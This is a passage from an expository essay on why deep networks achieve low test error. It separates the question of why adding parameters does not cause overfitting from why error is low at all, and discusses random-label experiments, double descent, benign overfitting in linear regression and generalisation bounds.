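# Why deep networks have low test error, and why explaining the absence of overfitting is not enough

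## Two questions about test error

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples, such as photographs labeled with what they show or recordings paired with their transcripts. The people who build these networks care mostly about new examples, and the share of new examples that a trained network gets wrong is its test error. Deep networks achieve low test error on images, speech and text, where earlier methods did not.

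Statistics gives a reason to expect large networks to have high test error. They often have far more parameters than training examples, so they can fit the examples exactly in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of which give worthless predictions on new data. Yet large networks predict well, and theorists have spent much of the past decade asking why. There are two questions to answer, because one can explain why a very large network does no worse on new data than a modest one without explaining why either does well.

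### Twenty mangoes

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a paper for philosophers, introduces the basic terms with an example about mangoes. A shopper wants to use a mango's colour and softness, each scored from 0 to 1, to predict whether it will taste good. Each mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier is any division of the square into a "good" region and a "bad" one.

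Suppose the shopper has tasted twenty mangoes and draws a straight line that puts eighteen of them on the correct side. The training error is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. If the line misclassifies 15 of the next 100 mangoes, the test error is about 15 per cent. The generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error, is about 5 percentage points. This assumes that the new mangoes come from the same source as the old ones.

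The shopper could also draw a winding border that gets all twenty mangoes right. Fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation, and it includes fitting any noise, such as a mango that tasted bad only because somebody had dropped it. A straight line has two parameters, the adjustable numbers that set its slope and height. A network with a thousand parameters is overparameterised here, meaning it has more parameters than training examples. Infinitely many borders fit the twenty mangoes but divide the rest of the square differently, so the data alone don't determine which to use. A method's inductive bias is whatever makes it pick one border over another that fits equally well.

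### One function, two directions

Write ε(N, P) for the test error of a network with N parameters after training on P examples.

The size question is why ε does not rise with N when P is held fixed. The textbook expectation is that test error first falls, as the network becomes able to express the pattern, and then climbs, as it starts to fit accidents of the sample. In deep learning, the error usually levels off or keeps drifting down instead, apart from a peak near the point where the network can only just fit the data (researchers call the resulting curve double descent). In *Theory IIIb*, for example, Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) widened every layer of a five-layer network for classifying photographs until its parameters far outnumbered the training images. The share of test images it got wrong did not increase, although the loss, the smoother quantity that training minimises, rose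 somewhat on test data.

The level question is why the plateau in test error is low and why it falls quickly as the number of training examples, P, grows. Test error plotted against P gives a learning curve, which is often close to a power law, ε ∼ P^(−β), over the measurable range. A larger learning-curve exponent, β, means faster learning. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) cites values of 0.3 to 0.5 for the best image classifiers of the time on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Halving the error takes four times the data at β = 0.5 and about ten times at β = 0.3.

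Their account of the plateau shows how cleanly the two questions come apart. A network starts training from random parameters, and two networks with different random starts end up as slightly different functions. As the network widens, those differences shrink in proportion to N^(−1/4). The extra test error they cause goes as their square, so roughly

ε(N, P) ≈ ε∞(P) + c·N^(−1/2),

where ε∞(P) is the error of an infinitely wide network. Averaging the outputs of some twenty networks removes most of the second term at moderate width, which is good evidence that the random start is its cause. The formula explains why growing the network stops mattering. It leaves ε∞(P) entirely open. That term could be 2 per cent or 50, and the curve in N would have the same shape.

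An extreme example is a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes. It passes the size test because its test error is 90 per cent however many parameters it has.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the experiments that made the puzzle famous. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. Random labels can't be predicted from the pictures, so nothing a network learns from this data can help on the test set. They then trained several ordinary networks without changing any settings.

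The networks reached between 99.3 and 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels, while test accuracy was about 10 per cent, which is chance. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training data when Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels or replaced the photographs with pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of about 1.28 million random labels without retuning. When only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the fraction until it reached 90 per cent. So the same network can learn the signal that remains in the labels and memorise the rest.

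A short theorem in the paper shows that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. The construction uses d parameters to project the points onto a line so that no two coincide. It then places n thresholds along the line, one just before each point, with a unit that switches on at each threshold. The first point activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so one can solve for the n output weights in order. For CIFAR-10, at the image size Zhang and colleagues used, this comes to about 102,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their small convolutional network.

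*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) points out that a measure of generalisation cannot explain why test error is low with real labels and at chance with random ones if it takes the same value in both cases. This rules out explanations that rest only on how rich a class of functions the network can express. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of that richness, is defined by how well the class can fit random labels, and here it is near its maximum. A forum essay, *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), notes that the older theory already had a problem, because its worst-case results, if tight, imply that a network with even 100,000 parameters should do nothing useful on new data.

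One natural reply was that engineers add regularisers, which discourage overfitting, so Zhang and colleagues tested networks with and without them. These regularisers included weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and random cropping, which shows the network shifted versions of each training image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results without random cropping.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, no weight decay | Test accuracy, weight decay | Training accuracy on random labels |
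|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 86.03% | 100% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 83.00% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 77.36% | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 53.35% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 50.39% | 99.34% |

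Weight decay raised test accuracy by about one percentage point, though in one case it lowered it slightly. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, added three or four points. Random cropping raised Inception's accuracy to about 89 per cent. Regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent with every regulariser on to 59.8 per cent with all of them off. But image augmentation alone brought it back to 73 per cent, and augmentation works by giving the network accurate information about photographs, such as that a shifted or slightly recoloured cat is still a cat. Even 59.8 per cent is far above chance, which is 0.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good test performance.

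Most later discussion of this paper focused on the random-label results, but the column of ordinary test accuracies deserves as much attention. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every input to every unit, and its design doesn't distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones. With regularisers off, Inception and the three-layer fully connected network both fit the training set perfectly. Both have about 33 to 35 parameters per training image, and both can memorise random labels. Yet Inception is wrong on 14 per cent of new images and the fully connected network on 48 per cent. Whatever keeps their size from ruining these networks operates in both, so explaining the absence of overfitting cannot explain the difference in their test error.

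The paper makes a second comparison of the same sort, without any deep training. Kernel methods predict from a fixed measure of similarity between examples, and they can be fitted exactly to the training data by solving a set of linear equations. Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 exactly in this way with two similarity measures and no regularisation. Test error was 46 per cent when they computed similarity from raw pixels, and 17 per cent when they first passed the images through a convolutional layer with 32,000 random filters.

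They also tested a popular explanation of why interpolation is harmless, which is that the method picks the solution with the smallest norm (roughly, the smallest weights overall) among those that fit the training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a better preprocessing step halved the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. A preference for small norm may well select a good solution for a given set of features. But it did not identify the better set of features, and the choice of features had a large effect on test error.

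### The gap is a different matter

It would be a mistake to say that the size question is about the generalisation gap and the level question is about the test error.

When training error is zero, the gap between training and test error equals the test error, as Zhang and colleagues note. The fully connected network with 48 per cent test error therefore has a gap of 48 percentage points, which seems to conflict with their opening remark that successful networks show a remarkably small difference between training and test performance. For interpolating networks, a full explanation of the size of the gap would also explain the test error.

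Training in a single pass, which is common for large language models, is the other extreme. The network trains on each example only once, so its error on an example just before training on it is already a measurement on new data. The gap between training error measured this way and test error is close to zero, however good or bad the network is. The classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image an aeroplane also has almost no gap, since its error is 90 per cent in both training and testing. As Sterkenburg and colleagues put it, the gap carries no information about how good the errors are in absolute terms.

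The size question applies to both the gap and the test error, since either might grow with N, but the level question is only about test error. A bound on the gap answers the level question when the bound is small and training error is known to be small, but a result showing only that the gap does not grow with N cannot answer it.

Classical theory has its own way of cutting up test error, and it helps to see where the two questions fall in it. Some error is unavoidable: if one mango in fifty with a given colour and softness is bad for reasons the shopper cannot observe, even a perfect rule will miss it. This is the noise floor, the test error of the best possible classifier. Approximation error is how much worse than that the best function available to the method is. Estimation error is how much worse again the function actually chosen is. Then

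test error = noise floor + approximation error + estimation error.

(Sterkenburg and colleagues count the noise floor as part of the approximation error.) A straight line through the mangoes may have a large approximation error, because no line is good, and a small estimation error, because twenty mangoes are enough to find a line close to the best one. The textbook climb in N is estimation error growing as there are more functions to choose from.

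For a network large enough to express nearly any function, approximation error is close to zero. The noise floor also seems low on standard benchmarks. Geiger and colleagues point out that mislabelled data should eventually stop the learning curve from falling, but that no such stop appears on various benchmarks. Almost all the remaining error is estimation error, so the first question is why estimation error does not grow with N, and the second is why it is small and shrinks fast with P. Estimation error probably also explains why the fully connected network did poorly. A wide enough fully connected network can be turned into a convolutional one by setting many of its weights to zero and making others equal, so it can express a good function, but training does not find one. The experiment does not settle whether the network in the table, with 512 units per layer, was wide enough to match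 Inception.

### Why an answer about level must mention the data

Two old results constrain what an answer to the level question can look like.

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns error averaged over all possible tasks. Suppose we fix which inputs in a finite set are used for training, and give equal weight to every possible way of labelling the whole set. Averaged over these labellings, every learning method has the same error on the inputs outside the training set, which is one half with two classes and nine tenths with ten. In the two-class case, whatever the training labels are, half of the labellings that agree with them put a given unseen input in class 0 and half put it in class 1, so any prediction for that input is right half the time.

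In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) study a case small enough to count the functions that fit the training data. The inputs are the 128 possible strings of seven yes-or-no values. If 64 of them are used for training, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit those perfectly and differ on the rest. A learner that picks one of these functions uniformly at random does no better than chance. Networks did much better when the true function was simple, because they are biased towards simple functions, but they too did badly when it was very complex. For comparison, the CIFAR-10 test set has 10^10,000 possible labellings.

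The theorem means that no property of the network alone can explain low test error, because any bias that helps on some tasks hurts by as much on others. Learning is still possible, and nobody thinks that real tasks are drawn uniformly from all labellings, but an explanation has to name a feature of the task and a matching feature of the learner. This requirement is much weaker for the size question, if it applies at all. Geiger and colleagues say that their scaling arguments depend very little on the specific data. This is an advantage in explaining why the curve is flat in N, but it also means that the arguments cannot give the curve's height.

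The curse of dimensionality limits how fast any method can learn if it assumes too little. Suppose a method labels a new point using the training examples close to it. With P examples spread through a space of d dimensions, the distance to the nearest one shrinks only as P^(−1/d), so halving that distance takes 2^d times as much data. For the mangoes, d is 2 and the method needs four times as much. For d = 20 it needs 1,048,576 times as much, so a thousand examples would have to become about a billion. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so d is 3,072 in the space of raw pixels.

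Other methods have the same problem as nearest neighbours. If we assume only that the target is smooth, meaning that small changes in the input produce proportionately small changes in the output, no method can guarantee a learning-curve exponent better than about 1/d. Real images do not fill their space, so their effective dimension is much lower than their pixel count. Geiger and colleagues cite an estimate of about 30 for CIFAR-10. But with an exponent of 1/30, halving the error would still take 2^30, or about a billion, times as much data, and 1/30 is far below the 0.3 to 0.5 that image classifiers achieve on ImageNet. The tasks must have much more structure than smoothness, and the networks must be exploiting it.

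The typical distance between neighboring training examples scales as P^(−1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters N. Adding parameters therefore does not bring the examples closer together, and a proof that adding parameters is harmless does not explain why test error is low when the examples are far apart.

### Who separated the questions

The size question was posed explicitly before the level question. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman listed three open problems about neural networks: why heavily parameterised ones do not overfit, what their effective number of parameters is, and why training does not get stuck in poor solutions. Louis's lecture slides, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, reproduce a 2020 commentary in which the physicist Lenka Zdeborová quotes the list and says the problems are still open. She words the third problem in terms of solutions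 that fit the training data but have a bad test error, which partly overlaps with the level question. The list does not include how fast error should fall with more data.

Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, set out to explain what they called the "non-overfitting puzzle". They observed that the test error of deep networks falls as the training set grows, as expected, and took the real puzzle to be the apparent lack of overfitting despite many more parameters than data. In their experiments they turned off the usual techniques for improving performance and remarked that optimal performance was not the goal. *Theory IIIb*, the follow-up memo of June 2018, gave an exact definition of no overfitting that matches the size question almost word for word: expected error does not get worse as one adds neurons or training steps.

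They propose that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, ends near a minimum-norm solution, which for classification is also the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. They thought this might explain away the generalisation puzzle. But the argument implies low test error only for what they call "low noise" data sets, roughly those in which a clean margin separates the classes. It assumes the data are like this, so it leaves open the level question of why photographs of cats and dogs should be, in a form a network can use.

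Geiger and colleagues distinguish the two questions most sharply. Their review treats two puzzles as largely explained: why training does not get stuck, and why more parameters help even after the network fits the data perfectly. It lists the paradox of dimensionality separately, as still unexplained. They close by writing that "the central question left to understand is performance", and how deep networks beat the curse of dimensionality. Two more recent papers make a similar complaint. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) starts by asking why networks do so well on unseen data, and remarks that much of the discussion is instead about why they do not overfit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that a useful theory of low test error has to cover the structure of the data and the solutions that training selects, as well as capacity.

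*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), from a group at Oxford, divides the subject differently. It separates the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from that of how architecture and tuning can improve a network that already generalises reasonably well. Mingard and colleagues call these the first-order and second-order questions, say that people often conflate them, and work on the first-order one. That question covers the size question and part of the level question, because it includes why training finds one of the rare functions that predict well. The paper links it to the curse of dimensionality.

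Mingard and colleagues class the rest of the level question as second-order, among what they call "tweaks and tricks". That is reasonable for the percentage point or so of accuracy that weight decay adds on CIFAR-10, but less so for the difference between the fully connected network and Inception. At 52 per cent accuracy, the fully connected network already generalises far better than chance, so under this division explaining that figure answers the first-order question, and the step from 52 to 86 per cent counts as refinement. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) uses the same division but acknowledges that it could be drawn in other ways.

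## When fitting noise does no harm

In linear regression, the effect of model size on test error can be calculated exactly. A linear model multiplies each feature, or measurement of the input, by a coefficient and adds up the results, so it has one parameter per feature. With more features than training examples, it can fit any labels exactly, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did with random ones. Several groups have derived formulas for the error of such a fit on new data. These formulas explain why extra parameters need not increase that error, but they also describe models that fit noise without harm and still predict almost nothing.

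### The second descent

The name "double descent" comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with N random wave-shaped features, which amounts to a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values. As N grew, test error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, where there were as many features as examples and the model had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell below the bottom of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. A two-layer network with all its weights trained behaved similarly on 4,000 digits. Its threshold for fitting the data exactly was near 40,000 parameters, because it had to match ten numbers per image, one for each class.

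The peak itself was not a new discovery. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites earlier work on it in statistical physics and pattern recognition from 1989 to 2000.

The peak occurs at N = P because, with as many parameters as examples, only one setting of the coefficients fits the data. That setting has to reproduce every label, including the noise, and some of the features it uses barely vary in the sample. Suppose a label is off by 0.3 and the only feature that can fit the error has the value 0.01 on that example. Its coefficient has to be 30, so the prediction for a new example on which the feature equals 1 is off by 30.

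With more features there are many exact fits, and some of them need no large coefficients. In a one-dimensional illustration, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points using 40 random features and then 4,000. The norm of the coefficients (their length as a vector, scaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

They explain the second descent by arguing that larger models can fit the training data exactly with smaller norm, and that small norm is a good inductive bias for data such as MNIST. The first claim is about the model, but how low the test error gets also depends on the second, which is about the data.

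### The fit that gradient descent finds

Nobody has to ask for a small norm, because gradient descent produces one. Write X for the table of training inputs with one row per example, y for the labels and w for the coefficients. On squared error, gradient descent repeats the step

w ← w + t Xᵀ(y − Xw),

where t is the step size and y − Xw lists the current errors. Each step therefore adds to w a combination of the training inputs. If w starts at zero, it remains such a combination throughout, and only one exact fit has that form, ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Any other exact fit equals ŵ plus a vector at right angles to every training input, since nothing else would leave the training predictions unchanged. By Pythagoras, the addition makes it longer. So ŵ is the minimum-norm solution, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.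 With the losses usual in classification, Poggio and colleagues note, a linear model that can separate the classes heads for the same rule from any starting point.

Suppose a linear model is trained on a single example with features (2, 1) and label 5. The coefficients (0, 5) and (2.5, 0) both fit it, but gradient descent from zero ends at (2, 1), the fit with the smallest norm. The larger feature gets the larger coefficient and contributes 4 of the 5 units in the prediction, whether or not it is the feature that matters.

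A similar calculation applies to a linear model with 10,000 features, each +1 or −1 at random, and a single training label that is wrong by 1. To fit the error, each coefficient changes by 1/10,000. These changes add up to 1 on the training example, but on a new example their signs mostly cancel, so the prediction changes by only about 0.01. The same arithmetic applies to the correct part of the label. If the true pattern consists of a small contribution from each of the 10,000 features, the model reproduces it on the training example but loses nearly all of it on a new one.

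### Is N the right thing to count?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent looks strange only because the parameter count N is a poor measure of complexity. They reanalysed the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on methods other than neural networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort examples into "leaves" by a series of questions. Belkin and colleagues first increased N by adding leaves to one tree. A tree can't have more leaves than there are examples, so past that point they increased N by averaging more and more trees. Adding leaves with the number of trees fixed gives an ordinary error curve, and so does adding trees with the number of leaves fixed. The peak occurs where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

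A similar switch occurs in linear regression when N exceeds P, though it is harder to see. The minimum-norm solution is then the same as the result of a two-step procedure. The first step builds P new features from the directions in which the inputs vary, without using the labels. The second fits P coefficients to those features. Adding raw features gives the first step more inputs to combine, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at P. Curth and colleagues define an effective number of parameters for predictions on new inputs and find that it stops rising once the model interpolates. The error curves return to the traditional U shape when they are plotted against this effective number.

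I find this persuasive for the methods they study, which are trees, boosting and linear regression. In a deep network the labels shape the features as well as the final coefficients, so the split into an unsupervised step and a fitted one does not carry over directly. The recount also does not explain why test error is low. Curth and colleagues acknowledge that the directions of greatest variation need not be the best ones for prediction, and cite the statistician John Tukey's view that they tend to be, unless nature is "downright mean".

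### Harmless noise, useless predictions

In the simplest case that Hastie and colleagues solve, all features are independent and vary equally. Let g be the number of parameters per training example, N/P. Let the true pattern have strength 1, meaning that always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1, and let the label noise have variance 0.1. Excess error is the mean squared error above the noise floor. For large N and P, with g above 1, it is

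(1 − 1/g) + 0.1/(g − 1).

The first term is signal that the model misses. The training inputs span only P of the N directions, so the minimum-norm solution captures a share P/N = 1/g of the pattern. The second term is the error from fitting noise. It grows without bound as g approaches 1, which is the peak of double descent. For large g it is close to 0.1/g, because of the cancellation of signs described above.

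| Parameters per example, g | Signal missed | Cost of fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The error due to noise falls a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom. The last model is still only about as good as always answering zero, though it would look like a complete success if we measured only the error due to noise. The lowest excess error above g = 1 is 0.53, at g ≈ 1.46, compared with 0.1 for a model with half as many parameters as examples.

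The norm of the solution doesn't reveal the problem either. The squared norm falls from 0.60 at g = 2 to 0.011 at g = 100, while the excess error rises from 0.60 to 0.99.

This example holds the strength at 1 as g grows, which spreads the same signal over more features. In the usual experiment, engineers enlarge a network while keeping the task fixed. Hastie and colleagues also study a case closer to that experiment, in which added features bring in signal that the smaller model lacked. The lowest error can then occur beyond g = 1, but if the features vary equally, the error still rises again when g is large enough.

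The same method does far better on data with a different structure. Suppose 20 hidden quantities determine the label, and every feature is a noisy measurement of some mixture of them. With the same signal strength and label noise, and 200 training examples, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives excess errors of about 1.85, 0.17, 0.03 and 0.02 at the four values of g in the table. Each added feature is another measurement of the same 20 quantities, so the measurement errors average out.

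At g = 100, both models have 20,000 parameters and 200 examples, and gradient descent trains them the same way. Fitting the noise adds at most 0.01 to each model's excess error. Yet one model's excess error is 0.99 and the other's is 0.02, and the whole difference comes from the data.

### The conditions for benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its excess error still approaches zero. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their successive directions of greatest variation. Two "effective ranks" describe what remains after setting aside the k strongest directions:

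r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

Both count directions, giving less weight to those with less variance. If the data vary equally along N directions, r₀ and R₀ both equal N. If one direction has far more variance than all the others combined, both are close to 1.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times P. Leaving out constants and a term for unlucky samples, and taking r₀ to be below P, the excess error is at most about

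‖w*‖² λ₁ √(r₀/P) + σ² (k*/P + P/R_{k*}),

where w* holds the true coefficients and σ² is the noise variance. The second part, the cost of noise, has a matching lower bound. Overfitting is benign when r₀/P, k*/P and P/R_{k*} all shrink to zero as P grows. In words, there must be few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and far more weak ones, of roughly similar variance, over which the noise can spread. The weak ones must also not add up to too much.

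The two data sets above, at g = 10 with 200 examples, differ mainly in the condition on the signal. With equal variances, P/R₀ is 0.1, so fitting the noise adds little test error, but r₀/P is 10, far too large to meet the condition on the signal. With 20 hidden quantities, 20 directions have variance 101 and the other 1,980 have variance 1. Then r₀/P is about 0.2, and with k = 20 both k/P and P/R_k are about 0.1.

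The assumption about where the signal lies enters the bound through ‖w*‖². A pattern that contributes a fixed amount to the labels through a direction of variance λ needs a squared coefficient proportional to 1/λ, so signal in weak directions makes ‖w*‖² very large and the bound too loose to be useful. The bound in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) counts all signal in the weak directions as error, because the model does not estimate signal in these directions, which are also the ones that hide the noise.

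Even leaving the signal aside, overfitting is benign for a fixed, infinite list of variances only under narrow conditions. If λ_k falls as a power of k times a power of log k, overfitting is benign only when the power of k is exactly −1 and the log factor keeps the sum of the variances finite. Many more patterns of variances allow benign overfitting when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than the sample size, which Bartlett and colleagues regard as the more typical case.

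*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues, more sceptically, that we should not generally expect benign overfitting in linear regression with squared error, because the minimum-norm solution typically fails to approach the best predictor even when the dimension grows much faster than the sample. The method suits some problems better than others. In the equal-variance example, its predictions shrink towards zero as g grows, so its excess error vanishes only if the true pattern is zero.

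Later work has extended the linear theory. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) covers classification with two classes. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, consider other norms, because Adam and Muon, two modern alternatives to plain gradient descent, favour solutions that are small in those norms. Their analysis splits the inputs into a few signal coordinates and M weak ones that absorb the noise. If the signal coordinates have variance about 1 and the weak ones have variance s², overfitting is benign for the ordinary norm when s²M is much smaller than P and P is much smaller than M.

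Similar conditions suffice for a family of norms, but not for the sum of absolute values. Barzilai and Shamir prove that with inputs of random sign and suitable noise, the excess error of the solution that minimizes this sum can grow like σ² log P. Earlier positive results for this norm relied on Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir's main guarantee again assumes that the true pattern lies entirely in the signal coordinates.

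### Wide networks and their plateau

The kernel regime, also called lazy training, connects regression to deep learning. In a sufficiently wide network, with suitable scaling, training changes each parameter so little that the internal features barely change. The network then acts as a linear model with a very large, fixed set of features. Unlike the regression above, it starts from random parameters instead of zero, and the trained function still depends partly on those initial values. This difference matters when comparing networks of different sizes.

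Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) used this picture in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* to derive the plateau formula that Geiger, Petrini and Wyart later summarised. The kernel measures similarity between inputs by averaging over the units in a layer, so its random fluctuations shrink as one over the square root of the width. At fixed depth, N grows as the square of the width, so these fluctuations scale as N^(−1/4), and the trained function fluctuates by the same order.

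Test error depends on the square of these fluctuations because a random start shifts the boundary between two classes slightly, sometimes one way and sometimes the other. The effects proportional to the shift cancel on average, leaving an effect proportional to its square. This argument is a scaling estimate, not a proof. It breaks down near the point where the network can only just fit the data. In a separate estimate, the output grows without limit there, which would explain the peak.

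They tested it by training five-layer networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. For large N, the test error followed roughly

0.054 + 6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4).

By this formula, going from a hundred thousand parameters to a million lowers the error from about 6.6 to 5.9 per cent, and adding more never lowers it below 5.4. The powers of N come from the theory, but the 5.4 per cent is a constant in the fitted curve. It depends on how well the infinitely wide network's similarity measure matches the task of telling odd digits from even.

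### Tempered overfitting

Trained networks usually do pay something for fitting noise. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify methods by what happens to test error as the number of examples grows without limit. It may reach the noise floor (benign), settle above it (tempered), or become arbitrarily bad, which in classification means chance (catastrophic). For kernel regression that fits the data exactly, the outcome depends on how fast the variances λ_i of the kernel's features fall:

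| Overfitting | How λ_i falls | Limit of test error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | i^(−1) (log i)^(−α), α > 1 | σ² | No well-known kernel in fixed dimension |
| Tempered | i^(−α), α > 1 | ασ² | Laplace kernel |
| Catastrophic | i^(−log i) or faster | Infinite | Gaussian kernel |

The derivation starts from an approximate error formula that agrees closely with experiments. For the Laplace kernel on d-dimensional data, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error settles at σ²/d. The same holds for the kernel of a standard, very wide fully connected network. Because σ²/d is small when d is large, tempered overfitting can be nearly benign in high dimensions.

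Deep networks outside the kernel regime also looked tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large convolutional network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Flipping more labels led to more test errors, and this effect persisted as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of test error. Networks that stopped training early, before fitting the noise, were close to benign. The data sets were moderate in size, so the results may not hold at the largest scales.

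This corrects the theory's name more than its answer to the size question. Interpolation does limited damage, in proportion to the noise, and standard benchmarks seem to contain little noise. The kernel result does not answer the level question, because the true function drops out of the formula in the limit of infinite data, and the error tends to ασ² for any target the kernel can represent. The limit is the same for a task that takes a thousand examples to learn and one that takes a trillion.

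Proofs are harder to get for networks that learn their features. Mallinar and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Frei and co-workers that two-layer networks can fit noisy data exactly and come close to the best possible error, but only for certain distributions and with at most about as many examples as input dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues had called extending their theorem to deep networks an important open problem, and noted that its assumptions fail even in the kernel regime. Hastie and colleagues add that the features in their models are given in advance, while a neural network learns its features and its predictor together, which could considerably change how an exact fit behaves.

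## Generalisation bounds and what they assume

The formulas for linear regression require a full description of the data, including the variance in every direction and where the signal lies. Nobody has such a description of photographs or text. A generalisation bound requires much less. It is a theorem of the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training examples, for a small δ that we choose in advance. The complexity term depends on things one can count or measure, such as the number of parameters or the size of the weights. It normally shrinks as the number of training examples grows, which this literature writes as n. If the right-hand side is no better than guessing, the bound is vacuous.

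A small bound that did not grow with the number of parameters would largely answer both the size question and the level question. Most bounds for deep networks are vacuous. Most of the few exceptions rely on the fact that the trained network compresses well, which itself needs an explanation.

### From one classifier to a whole class

Suppose we fix a classifier before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on n examples understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this chance equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, t is about 0.015. A held-out test set of this size therefore measures true error to within one or two percentage points, so we don't need a generalisation bound to find out how accurate a network is. Such a bound is interesting only if it explains the accuracy by something that happened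 in training.

The same calculation fails for the training examples, because training selects a classifier that does well on them. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close simultaneously, on the same sample, for every classifier the method could return. If there are M classifiers, the probability that the bound fails for at least one of them is at most M times the bound on the failure probability for a single classifier, so t becomes √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/2n).

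Most classes are infinite, so theorists replace ln M with a measure of how flexibly the class can label points. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide three mangoes into good and bad in all eight ways if they do not lie in a row, but it cannot divide any four in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3. The complexity term is roughly the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to n. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that uniform convergence holds for every possible source of data exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

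Deep networks have too much capacity for VC bounds to be useful. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give the VC term for a network of depth d and width h trained on n examples as roughly dh/√n. For five layers of 1,024 units trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits, this is about 21 before constants, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is also vacuous for the two-layer networks of Zhang and colleagues, which can fit any labels on n points and so have a VC dimension of at least n.

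Explaining why deep networks have low test error also does not require a guarantee for every data distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

### Norms and margins

After the random-label experiments, many theorists replaced the parameter count with the size of the weights that training actually produces. A network with small weights changes its output slowly. If it also classifies the training examples by a wide margin, meaning that the score for the right class is well above every other score, then many slightly different networks give the same answers and can count as one. Up to constants and logarithms, a typical complexity term is

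(B d √h / (γ √n)) × S × r.

Here B is the size of the largest input, γ is the margin, S is the product over all layers of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, and r is how far training moved the weights, relative to their size.

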